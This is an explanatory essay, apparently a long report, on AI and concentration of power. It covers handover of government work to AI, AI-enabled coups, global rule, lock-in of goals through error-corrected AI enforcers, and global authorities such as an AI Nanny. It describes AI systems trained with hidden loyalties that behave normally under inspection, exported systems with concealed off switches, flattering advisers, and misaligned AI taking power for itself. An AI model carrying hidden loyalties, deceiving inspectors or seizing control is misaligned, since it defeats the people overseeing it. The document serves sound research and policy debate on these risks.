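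In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) doubts the disavowal and thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover. Williams also cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours it. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects instead that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such AI at all, and that the companies have made that decision without asking anyone.

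Even if nobody at any company wants AI to govern, the line between governing and doing jobs could blur. Imagine that a ministry uses an AI system to award disability benefits:

1. The system recommends who should receive the benefit, and an official decides.
2. The recommendations are usually good, so the official approves hundreds a day and rarely examines one.
3. The ministry dismisses the staff who used to assess cases. Soon nobody there can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.
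4. The minister asks the system how to rewrite the rules, because nobody else understands how they work in practice.

The minister still signs everything, but whether the AI system now governs depends on whether the ministry could take the work back. Many parliaments let a central bank set interest rates, but they can change the law and find other economists to do the job. A ministry with no one left to assess claims could legally dismiss the system but couldn't do so in practice.

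AI research is probably the most consequential work to delegate, because whoever does it shapes every later system. In November, Amodei accepted that "we may want limits" on AI systems that autonomously create their successors, and said Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for its model Claude to build successive frontier models with full autonomy. The company had reported in a stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Writing code is different from choosing what to build, but the work is getting harder for people to check.

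Unlike a seizure, a handover needs consent, or at least indifference, and Williams describes it as extremely unpopular with the general public. Legislatures can also withdraw powers one by one, as long as there are still staff who could exercise them. A worldwide handover would require governments that distrust each other to rely on the same system, or on systems that reach a binding agreement among themselves. The United States and China would still be rivals if each let a different AI system run its affairs. The larger danger may be that a partial handover makes a seizure easier, because a system that already manages payments, power grids and weapons orders for a dozen governments would have much less left to seize.

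### Why rulers have needed other people

People who want to rule through AI may already hold office or run a company, but they have always needed other people to enforce their will. Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI in 2026, wrote about this in September in the first essay on the company's AI Futures blog, though he wrote in his own name. He argues that political power has depended on the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, and of the workers whose taxes paid for them. He quotes the philosopher David Hume's remark that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion.

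Coups have failed because of this dependence. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but commanders of elite units balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

An illegal order is more likely to fail if it has to pass through many people. If it must go through ten commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying regardless of what the others do, the chance that all ten obey is about 35%. With fifty commanders it is about 0.5%. Real officers watch one another, so refusal and obedience both spread, and a confident plotter may get everyone to obey. But the plotter can never be sure of this in advance, and that uncertainty deters many attempts.

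Ball expects automation to weaken the check. Autonomous weapons may let a state use force without the cooperation of soldiers or police, and AI could run most of the bureaucracy. In the calculation, fifty copies of one AI model would replace the fifty commanders. The copies have the same training, so they would probably all respond to the order the same way, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on that training.

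That could also make coups harder. A model that reliably refused illegal orders in every copy would be better at preventing a coup than any officer corps, since nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. Much therefore depends on who decides what the models refuse to do and whether anyone else can check. Ball warns that people can lose their power even while they keep voting, because elected leaders who no longer need the public's cooperation have less reason to give the public anything in return.

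### Three risk factors for a coup

The most systematic treatment of this route is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. Forethought's shorter version, *AI-enabled coups*, identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. The report identifies three risk factors.

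**An AI workforce loyal to one leader.** *AI-enabled coups* notes that even dictators rely on others to maintain their power. A head of state could escape this dependence by replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure. A president could argue that a robot unit must obey its commander-in-chief, as soldiers do, while leaving out the soldier's duty to refuse a plainly illegal order. He could hide this only up to a point, since other people could read the contracts and ask what the machines will do when a court and the president disagree.

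**Hidden loyalties.** Someone who helps develop an AI system could train it to serve them secretly while behaving normally for everyone else. The army or the tax office would then install it willingly. Christiano's point about systems that recognise tests also applies here, because inspectors who see only good behaviour cannot tell an honest system from one waiting for a signal. If AI systems also do most of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty might pass from one generation to the next without anyone inserting it again. Doing this alone would be hard, however, because at a large developer many people and automated checks examine the training of a major model, and a single colleague who noticed something odd could expose the plot.

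**Exclusive access.** A few people might have sole access to AI good enough for planning a coup. The report distinguishes two ways this could happen. One AI project could get far ahead of the others, or a small group inside a leading project could keep the project's best systems from everyone else, including their colleagues. In the second case, the public might see several closely matched companies and conclude that none had a dangerous advantage, while three executives could use a million copies of a much better system.

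Wider access would remove this risk, but it could also help malicious people do harm. Ball opposes letting any single actor or small group dominate the rest, but also thinks the balance would be wrong if any malicious individual could easily harm thousands or millions of people. Giving courts, legislators and rival agencies early access to the strongest systems would reduce the danger of a coup, with less risk of misuse than releasing those systems to everyone.

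Tom Davidson, one of the report's three authors, has also described the forms such a takeover might take. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, distinguishes three of them, and each would meet different resistance:

| Form of takeover | What AI supplies | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters subvert an existing military | Weapons and units that obey without human soldiers | Units that people still command, and other branches of the forces |
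| A private group builds its own armed force | Weapon designs, planning, and control of drones and robots | A government that finds the factory and seizes it |
| An elected leader dismantles checks and balances | Officials and police who never refuse | Courts, legislators and voters, if anyone still enforces their decisions |

### What stands in a plotter's way

A court can declare an order illegal, but it relies on other people to enforce the judgment. Ball opens his essay with James Madison's 1788 doubt that "parchment barriers" would hold back those who seek power. If all the police are machines that answer to the president, a judge has only the written law to rely on. Qureshi quotes Rose Hadshar, who also co-wrote the report, as saying that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that it is not clear they would still work against a vast and very fast AI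 workforce. For example, a supreme court that takes two months to hear a case could do little to stop a takeover that lasts a weekend.

Still, a state with excellent AI would need years to replace most of its soldiers and police, because factories must build the robots, a legislature must fund them, and generals must be willing to give up their troops. During that time, the people who stand to lose power still have it, and they can insist that the machines obey court orders and refuse to act against the constitution. A very rapid takeoff would shorten this process but not eliminate it. Armies therefore look like a stronger obstacle than courts in the first years, and automation of the army looks like the best warning sign.

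Rivalry between government agencies offers another defence. Madison and the other founders of the United States wanted to set ambition against ambition, and Ball would apply the same principle to AI. If the army, the police and the courts bought their AI systems from different developers, a plotter would have to corrupt several systems, which could also check each other's work. But governments like the savings from using a single supplier, and when one company's AI is clearly better, every agency will want it.

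A company that wanted to rule would start in the weakest position, because it has no army and the state where it operates can take it over. It could try to build weapons in secret, but this would be difficult on the scale needed to defeat a modern state. Its prospects would be better if the government's forces already ran on its models and those models had a hidden loyalty to the company. Amodei has said that *The Adolescence of Technology* discusses the danger of AI companies usurping power and strongly opposes it. That is welcome, but states do not normally rely on the good intentions of the companies that supply their weapons.

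The plotters would also have to worry about their own AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting such a coup makes it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotters must trust AI to carry out the coup, and they cannot easily use other people to control it, because those people might refuse or talk. This risk might make an ambitious general hesitate if he understood it, but a general who didn't could take power and then lose it to the AI.

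### From one country to the world

A completely successful coup would still leave nearly 200 other states outside the new ruler's control. Even the United States has only about 4% of the world's people.

The ruler could hardly occupy the rest of the world by traditional means. A common military rule of thumb is that holding down a hostile population takes 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For a world of eight billion people, that comes to 160 million, several times the number of soldiers on active duty in all the world's armies. Robots might one day do this work, but building a robot army would depend much more on factories, metals and batteries than on designs.

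Empires got round this problem by ruling indirectly. Britain governed some 300 million people in India with about a thousand senior civil servants, because Indian clerks, soldiers and princes did most of the work. A ruler with a large lead in AI might try something similar:

1. The ruler secures the home state, its data centres and its supply of chips.
2. Weaker governments receive AI systems that make their countries richer and keep their leaders in office. Those that refuse lose access, or face cyberattacks and AI-assisted plots to replace them.
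3. The exported systems contain a hidden loyalty or a remote off switch, so a client government that rebels loses its police and its tax office on the same day.
4. The ruler then finds a way to disarm, subvert or come to terms with the states that are too strong to coerce.

The second and third steps could give one government great power over dozens of others without an invasion. But those other governments would have to run their security forces on foreign software they cannot inspect. Many states already exclude foreign suppliers from their telephone networks for fear of spying, and they would have more reason to be careful with robot police. A country that feared the leader could also buy somewhat worse AI from a competitor. So the plan works best if the leader's systems are so much better that refusing them looks like accepting national decline, and that again requires a wide and lasting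 lead.

The fourth step is the hardest. Nuclear deterrence would still protect the strongest states unless the ruler could disable almost all of their nuclear weapons. A coup inside a nuclear power would avoid that problem, because whoever took over the government would also control its weapons. AI that helped one plotter seize power in Washington might help an ally do the same in Moscow. But each further coup would have to overcome that country's own generals, judges and rival agencies, who would be on their guard after the first.

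Asked on CBS in September 2026 whether he would give up the technology to the government, Amodei said that a single government could abuse it just as easily as a single company could. He preferred some kind of oversight or joint governance by a combination of democratically elected governments. Under such an arrangement, several countries could notice and resist a coup in any one of them. Amodei thought it would take years of work to set up, but in January he had estimated that powerful AI might be only one or two years away.

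The attempt to rule the world could also end in partition. Two or three governments that had each used AI to end their dependence on soldiers and voters might find it too dangerous to conquer one another and divide the remaining countries among themselves. Most of humanity would then live under unaccountable rule, although there would be no singleton, and each ruler would still have armed rivals who might benefit from his downfall.

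## Why might such rule last when past tyrannies ended?

A harmful world order could be a catastrophe even if it collapsed after a few years. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years and murdered about a quarter of its people. But the survivors of a short tyranny can rebuild, and in the bleakest version of the worry about AI, they never could. History seems to be evidence against that version, since most of the harshest regimes of the last century ended within a lifetime.

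### How past tyrannies ended

Foreign armies destroyed several past tyrannies, including Nazi Germany after 12 years. Revolts ended others, usually once soldiers stopped defending the ruler, as in Romania in 1989. Some regimes softened after a leader died: the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin, and China turned towards markets after Mao. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, groups these causes in its guide *Risks of stable totalitarianism* as external competition, internal resistance and the succession problem. It concludes that they have so far stopped any oppressive regime from lasting unchanged for more than about a century.

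Rulers also fall out with one another. The economist Bryan Caplan, commenting on George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for Econlib, objected that Orwell had neglected a possible power struggle within the ruling Inner Party. Caplan thought such a struggle would be enough to change the regime.

Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* may have influenced expectations too much. According to *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability*, many people have absorbed from the novel the assumption that dictatorships are stable, although there is no evidence that a world like Orwell's could exist. Anyone who expects a permanent tyranny therefore has to explain what would make it last when past tyrannies ended.

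### Caplan's totalitarian dilemma

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) offered an explanation of why such rule might last. In extracts that Econlib (2005) published before the book came out, he asked whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. If it was luck, future dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

Caplan thought a regime's survival depended mainly on succession. A regime outlives its founder only if the next leaders believe in it as firmly as he did, and contact with freer countries tends to weaken that belief. This creates what Caplan called the totalitarian dilemma, because a regime that sealed its future leaders off from foreign influence would fall dangerously behind its rivals in technology and wealth.

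A totalitarian world government would face no pressure from other countries. There would be no freer country to tempt its next generation of leaders, no rival to fall behind, and no one to invade. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by the government's policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere.

The lack of an outside world might also hurt the ruler. One of Caplan's readers, Herb Kahler, replied that a would-be world despot would have no foreign enemy to blame, and so would lose a common excuse for taking extraordinary powers. This would probably matter more while the despot was gaining power than after he had secured it.

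Even a world government would face the problem of its ruler's death. Caplan, who put the chance of a thousand-year world tyranny at 5% (reprinted in Econlib, 2008), wrote that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". Dictators have tried to put off succession by prolonging their lives. According to 80,000 Hours, North Korea's founder, Kim Il-Sung, received blood transfusions from young people, and Kazakhstan's president spent millions on longevity research that reportedly produced only a yoghurt drink.

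An end to ageing might help such rule last, but how much is disputed. In a podcast description, 80,000 Hours reports Caplan's view that if Stalin had achieved immortality, there would be an 80% chance that he still ruled Russia. Stalin died in 1953, and an 80% chance of staying in power for the next 65 years implies that coups, wars, assassins and revolts together had only about a 0.3% chance of removing him in any one year. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher and the podcast's next guest, disagreed. The 80% figure does look too high, because Stalin's colleagues had reason to fear another purge and could not have waited for an ageless Stalin to die.

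So world government and longer life would together deal with some of the causes that ended past regimes, and AI might weaken the rest:

| What ended past regimes | Under a world government | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign defeat | No foreign power remains | AI could help stop a new rival from forming |
| Comparison with freer neighbours | No freer country remains | AI could control what people read and hear |
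| A leader's death | Still a danger | AI systems could keep pursuing the leader's aims |
| Splits among the rulers | Still a danger | The ruler would need fewer powerful subordinates |
| Revolt | Still a danger, but without help from abroad | AI could find organisers early, and robot police would not change sides |

### From a yearly risk to a lifespan

A regime need not be invulnerable to last for centuries. If its chance of collapse is the same every year, call it *h*, then its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Small changes in *h* make an enormous difference:

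| Chance of collapse each year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Time until collapse is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | practically zero | 7 years |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | about 690 years |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | about 6,900 years |

Risks from different causes roughly add up. Suppose foreign war, revolt, succession and splits among the rulers each bring a 1% chance of collapse a year. The total is about 4%, which gives the regime even odds of falling within 17 years. If the ruler eliminates the first three, the remaining 1% still gives even odds of collapse within 69 years. For the regime to last a thousand years, he has to make every cause of collapse extremely rare, including those nobody has thought of. This is a strong reason to doubt that better surveillance or longer life alone would produce a permanent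 tyranny.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk of collapse, however, makes very long rule more likely than the average risk would imply. Suppose a regime is equally likely to be fragile, with a 1% yearly risk, or sturdy, with a 0.01% risk. The average is about 0.5%, and a regime with exactly that risk would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. Yet the actual chance is about 45%, because a sturdy regime has about a 90% chance of lasting that long. Someone who thinks durable tyranny is probably impossible, but isn't sure, should therefore give some weight to very long lifespans.

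The yearly risk would vary, and would probably be highest in the first years, while defeated rivals still had weapons and supporters and the ruler still depended on people. A regime that survived that period would be more likely to last than its early record would suggest.

### How AI could keep a ruler's aims in force

The most detailed argument that the risk could fall close to zero is *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report on Forethought's website by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and what people could do with it if they wanted to fix a set of goals for a very long time. In outline, they could proceed like this:

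1. They record the goals in a form that can settle new cases. A written constitution is short, and later readers argue about it. An AI system that has learned the goals in detail can answer questions that its makers never considered. A working digital copy of a founder's brain, if anyone ever managed to make one, could do the same.
2. They store this system as data, in many copies, and use error correction to repair any damage.
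3. They hand the work of government and enforcement to AI systems with the same goals. These do not age, retire or raise children who think differently.
4. They check the working systems against the stored originals. If one has drifted, they replace it with a fresh copy.
5. They spread the copies and the machinery over many sites, so that no earthquake or fire can destroy them all.
6. They give the institution enough power to defeat any challenger and to stop new ones from arming.

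Finnveden and his co-authors concluded that such an institution could competently pursue almost any set of goals, good or bad, for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They claimed only that this would be technically possible and did not predict that anyone would do it. The sixth step also assumes that most of the world's economic and military power backs the institution at the outset, which the second and third premises of the argument about global rule are meant to establish.

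The second step is the easiest to defend, because ordinary computers already correct errors. A large AI model takes up roughly ten trillion bits. If each bit had a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any week, a single copy would pick up about ten million errors a week. With seven copies, a computer could compare them once a week and reset each bit to the value that most of them hold. An error would then survive only if at least four copies had flipped the same bit since the last comparison. The chance of even one wrong bit surviving at any point in a million years would be about 2%, and more copies would lower it further.

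The calculation assumes that errors occur independently. An enemy who altered four copies would win the vote, and an insider who changed the software that counts the votes might too. Error correction protects the goals from decay, but people or machines still have to protect the copies from attack.

Riedel has connected this argument to Bostrom's term "singleton". As *What is lock-in?* summarises Riedel's definition, an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change over time. The lock-in is global if it applies to all life that originates on Earth.

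Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, reached a similar view by asking why past emperors could not keep things as they were forever. He pointed to death, generational turnover, natural events such as changes in climate, and "chaos", meaning that governments have never been able to monitor most of what goes on. He thought technology could greatly reduce all of these. His most extreme example is a population of digital people living in a virtual environment whose operators reset it whenever an important feature changes. Karnofsky called his earlier treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and said he was far from confident.

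He also noted that a society has to keep rejecting lock-in to avoid it, but might need only a few years to make it permanent. If each generation has a 2% chance of choosing lock-in, the chance that at least one of the next fifty does so is about 64%. This is a reason to worry about lock-in even if few governments ever want it, provided it is irreversible.

### Surveillance and binding commitments

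MacAskill and Moorhouse treat lock-in as one of several challenges that an intelligence explosion would bring, and the mechanisms they describe don't depend on digital people. One is surveillance. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for 16 million citizens, or about one for every 180 people. At that ratio, a world of eight billion would need some 44 million officers, any of whom might be disloyal. AI could read messages, watch camera footage and look for signs of conspiracy without those officers. It could also follow up every suspicion, so a plot might be discovered while it still had only a few members.

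Binding commitments are a less familiar way for such rule to last. Ordinary treaties and constitutions hold only while the people with power choose to honour them. AI might let those people give up that choice. Suppose two governments have divided the world between them but distrust each other. They jointly design AI systems to enforce the division, inspect them together, and give them control of the most dangerous weapons. Neither government can then attack the other or leave the agreement. A partition between tyrants, which would normally be prone to war, might then last as long as a singleton.

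The same tool could serve good purposes, such as a permanent ban on slavery or a guarantee that elections take place. Karnofsky also accepts that some lock-in, for example of human rights protections, could be good. But people who bind themselves lose the chance to correct mistakes, and they may have to decide in a hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology with a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Terms set in such a hurry could stay in force long after the people who drafted them had changed their minds.

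Some decisions might be hard to reverse even without an enforcement system. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect races to grab resources beyond Earth and warn that the chance to influence the outcome could end early. Whoever secured most of those resources in the first few years might be too strong to challenge afterwards.

### Drifting aims and wrong aims

Even if a goal is stored perfectly, later rulers may not apply it as its founders intended. The American ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" has had the same wording since 1791, but courts now use it to forbid punishments that its drafters accepted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would answer that a stored AI system, unlike a dead drafter, can explain what it meant. That would help settle disputes about wording, but it would help less when rulers learn things that change how they apply the goal.

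An AI system that governs for 500 years will meet technologies and kinds of resistance its makers did not foresee. If it learns from them, its aims may shift as its understanding changes. If its keepers regularly reset it to prevent this, it loses what it has learned about recent resistance. Experienced systems could instead make the plans, while freshly restored copies read the records and approve or reject them. This could work, but the fresh copies would have to understand an unfamiliar world, probably with help from the systems they were supposed to check. Developers today have no reliable method for updating an AI system's knowledge while guaranteeing that its aims stay the same.

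A more basic problem is that the systems' aims may be wrong from the start. Error correction preserves any faults that training produced. If an enforcement system has learned to seek high scores instead of what was intended, as Christiano fears, every stored copy will have the same fault. The systems might behave as intended for decades and then fail together in some new situation.

Such a failure of alignment would be a disaster for a dictator, but it might not free anyone else. The AI systems might stop enforcing his orders, giving people a chance to organise, or they might keep control and pursue their own aims, with the same immunity to ageing and decay. Failed alignment is therefore good evidence that a dictator could not use AI to secure lasting rule, but only weak evidence that AI systems could not establish lasting rule themselves.

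### Rulers who misjudge and quarrel

Dictators also make ruinous mistakes. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* gives Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's on Kuwait as examples, and presents a mathematical model of dictatorship. In the model, repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence and makes worse decisions. Repression and bad decisions then reinforce each other, and better-informed subordinates have no chance to stop him.

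AI advisers could weaken this cycle if they were both competent and loyal, because a ruler would not have to fear that an able adviser wanted his job. But he might train them to please him and end up with much more skilful flatterers than any human courtier, or he might ignore their advice even when it was excellent.

A world ruler would also be less likely to lose power through mistakes. Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union led to his defeat because the Soviets could fight back. Mao stayed in power after his Great Leap Forward, a forced programme of industry and collective farming, caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. With no foreign state to exploit an error, a world ruler's misjudgments would more often cause suffering without ending the regime.

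Quarrels among the rulers look more dangerous to the regime, especially when they are locking in its goals. A small group that has seized power must agree on which goals to make permanent, and each member knows that whoever loses that argument may never get another chance. Caplan's point about the Inner Party applies more strongly here than to ordinary factions, which can hope to win a later dispute.

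A sole ruler avoids this but must decide whether to keep the power to change the machine's goals. If he gives it up, he will be subject to the machine too, which few dictators would want. If he keeps an override, someone can steal it, inherit it or trick him into using it, and the succession problem returns. A ruler who wants to stay in charge may therefore put off lock-in for as long as he lives. With a normal lifespan, he might die before deciding. If he stops ageing, he could delay indefinitely, and the regime's survival would depend on his guarding the override and never changing his mind.

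### Lost information

Central planners have struggled to learn what is happening locally. A factory manager knows which machine is about to break, and a farmer knows which field floods, but both have reasons to hide bad news from a government that punishes it. AI could collect much more information and process it faster, but it could not make frightened people honest about what they want or know. A regime that had abolished markets would also lack prices to show what is scarce.

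Lost information may make a regime poor without making it weak. Caplan, in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, notes that communist states gave bad incentives for producing consumer goods but good ones in the sectors they cared about, such as the military, the secret police and border guarding, where their work was often world-class. Poverty mattered to Soviet leaders partly because richer countries were pulling ahead. A world government would have no such countries to compare itself with, so lost information is more likely to bring down a regime that still has rivals.

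### Rivals and distance

Karnofsky considered competition between societies the hardest obstacle for technology to remove. A government with total control at home can still lose a war, and a critique on Robin Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias* stressed that such competition could keep the world changing. Karnofsky gave three reasons why this competition might stop. The first power to automate research could, within months, gain a lead equivalent to several centuries. The major powers could negotiate a division of territory and commit to respecting it. Space settlements might also be much easier to defend than to attack.

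The first of these depends on a rapid takeoff and a very wide lead, and the second on enforceable agreements between enemies. The third is little more than a guess. Karnofsky thought that even continued competition might not result in freedom, because military pressure could favour the most productive and aggressive digital beings until they populated most of the galaxy, whatever anyone had wanted.

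Distance also makes control difficult. A radio message takes up to about 22 minutes to reach Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. A government on Earth would learn of a revolt near that star more than four years late, and its reply would arrive more than eight years after the revolt began. Human empires with much shorter delays lost control of distant colonies.

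A ruler could send AI enforcers with the settlers. If the AI systems on every ship had the same goals and could correct their own errors, the colonies would not need orders from Earth. But no central authority could then repair a colony whose systems had gone wrong. If each of a thousand colonies had an independent 0.1% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. A ruler who feared this could forbid anyone to leave the solar system, which would end any hope of a distant colony escaping the regime.

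## Would a single global authority have to be harmful?

The argument's fourth premise is that a single global authority would not answer to the people it governs and would do them great harm. Neither claim follows from the existence of such an authority. The machinery that might keep a tyranny in power for centuries could also keep a decent government in power.

The last two don't imply each other either. A world federation with free elections could let a majority persecute a minority, and an AI system that answered to nobody might do nothing except prevent nuclear war.

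### The case for one authority

Bostrom argues that some problems may be unsolvable as long as many independent powers exist. Arms races are the simplest example. Each of two states would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but a state that holds back alone may end up at its rival's mercy. So each state races, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if they had both held back. An authority that could detect and punish cheating would remove the reason to race.

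Bostrom's other examples include a race to colonize space that wastes most of the resources it is meant to capture, and evolutionary pressures that slowly make life worse for everyone. A singleton created before anyone gains a decisive technological advantage could also stop them from using it against everyone else, so someone who fears an AI tyranny might have a reason to want a world authority.

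Such an authority might do little else. The people living under it, or their elected representatives, could set its goals, and people could still pursue conflicting aims, as citizens of liberal democracies do. A good global authority might also preserve a variety of societies, so that people in a badly run region could see a better one and copy it.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. This trend is weak evidence, because empires have also broken up, and the number of United Nations member states has risen from 51 in 1945 to 193 now.

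The main difficulty is that a body strong enough to stop the most powerful state from building a weapon could do many other things to that state. Bostrom accepts that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

### When survival might require global enforcement

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gave a more urgent reason to consider such an authority. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

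- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone wants to prevent.
- No reliable mechanism solves global problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

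Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon regardless of punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99.9% of them, at least eight would still succeed, and each might destroy a city.

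Only near-perfect prevention would be enough. In the system Bostrom describes as one way this might work, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI would examine the recordings as they came in and refer suspicious activity to officers, who could send police or a drone. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, he calculates, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. One country that refused to take part could endanger all the others, so some authority would have to make every state comply.

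Other black balls, such as a new weapon that gave victory to whoever struck first, would tempt governments. Domestic surveillance would be little help against such a weapon and might even make war worse, because governments with more control over their people can mobilise them more effectively. This case would call for a global authority that could forbid states from using the weapon.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better one. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

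Bostrom's hardest question is when to build a surveillance system on this scale. It would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery could spread within days, so governments would have to build it before they knew they needed it. He accepts that even a system kept on standby could make oppression more likely, and suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before it can operate. That would help against a lone abuser, but less against a government that had already taken control of those parties.

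Even if the hypothesis is true, it justifies only the power to enforce a few prohibitions that nearly everyone supports. But Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower would also be enough to enforce them, so a world could avoid destruction by a dangerous technology and still end up under a harmful global order. He suggests starting with limited measures, such as tighter control of DNA synthesis and background checks for laboratory staff. These would address only some dangers, but they would not require anyone to wear a camera.

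### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a machine as global guardian and wondered whether this might be the best way to reach a singularity that reflects human values. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to a worldwide surveillance network and in control of robots. It would prevent dangerous technology, including more advanced AI, until people understood how to proceed.

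Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* presents an AI guardian as one way Chalmers's argument for superintelligence could fail, since humanity might choose to stop short of it. The guardian could block the singularity forever or only delay it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, the design would let the guardian reinterpret its goals when people ask it to, and would require it to hand control to another AI at a set time.

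That handover date is the main protection against permanent rule, and it works only if the system's goals still include honouring it when the time comes. The entry also reports an objection by AI risk researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who thought that programming a safe guardian would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a fully trustworthy superintelligence. If they are right, the guardian could not give people much extra time to solve those problems, because they would have to solve most or all of them before switching it on.

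Goertzel acknowledged that the guardian would carry its own risks. He has not supported every attempt to slow AI, and when campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he argued in *Don't Shut Down AI Development* (Goertzel, 2023) for opening up development instead.

### Despotism, ambition and moral diversity

The philosopher Immanuel Kant wanted lasting peace, but in his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace* he preferred a federation of free states to a merger of all states under one power. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

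Kant's fear is less bleak than the modern one because he predicted that the despotism would collapse. But his prediction depends on laws being hard to enforce over long distances, and AI surveillance and robot police might remove that obstacle. His worry about despotism would then still apply, without his reason for expecting it to end.

Another objection is that a contest for absolute power favours people who are willing to lie, betray allies and use violence. The economist Friedrich Hayek devoted a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) to why "the worst get on top" in totalitarian systems. Suppose 2% of those in a position to seize power are ruthless, and a ruthless person is 50 times as likely as anyone else to succeed. About half of the successful rulers would then be ruthless.

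This is a strong argument against trusting whoever wins a race or a coup. It applies less to an authority that states create by treaty, because they can choose its officials by other means and divide its powers. But the top posts in such an authority would carry more power than any political office in history, so they would attract the same kind of people later. An AI ruler would not have won office through personal ambition, though its training could still have favoured deception.

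Even a kind ruler could do great harm by making the moral opinions of one period permanent. A well-meaning world ruler in 1700 might have regarded slavery as natural. Opposition to it grew from small groups, such as the Quakers, who were free enough to disagree and persuade others.

A narrow ruling group might lack rare but important moral insights. If one person in 10,000 has such an insight, a ruler chosen at random has a 0.01% chance of having it, while a random group of 10,000 people has about a 63% chance of including at least one person who does. The members of a real ruling clique would probably resemble one another, so the clique would be less likely to include such a person than a random group of the same size.

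Sharing power more widely also adds risk if each holder can act alone. Suppose one person in a million would use that power to destroy everything. A group of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a group of a million a 63% chance. This is a reason to require joint decisions for the most dangerous actions, but not to reduce the number of people who can influence a society's values.

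### Could rule by a superintelligence be legitimate?

Most arguments about a good AI ruler assume that good results would justify its power. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tested that assumption in April with a thought experiment that gives the proposal favourable terms. The imagined arrangement must meet five conditions:

1. An AI system far more capable than any person or institution has a defined role in government.
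2. A constitution limits it to a specified task, such as checking compliance with a treaty.
3. National, regional and local governments keep all other powers.
4. Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
5. It loses its role unless they renew its authority at regular intervals.

Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its assigned job, so the problems he finds would remain even if alignment were largely solved. He then applies six tests, drawn mostly from political theory:

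| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and a remedy needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is debatable |
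| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | Fails, and a remedy needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
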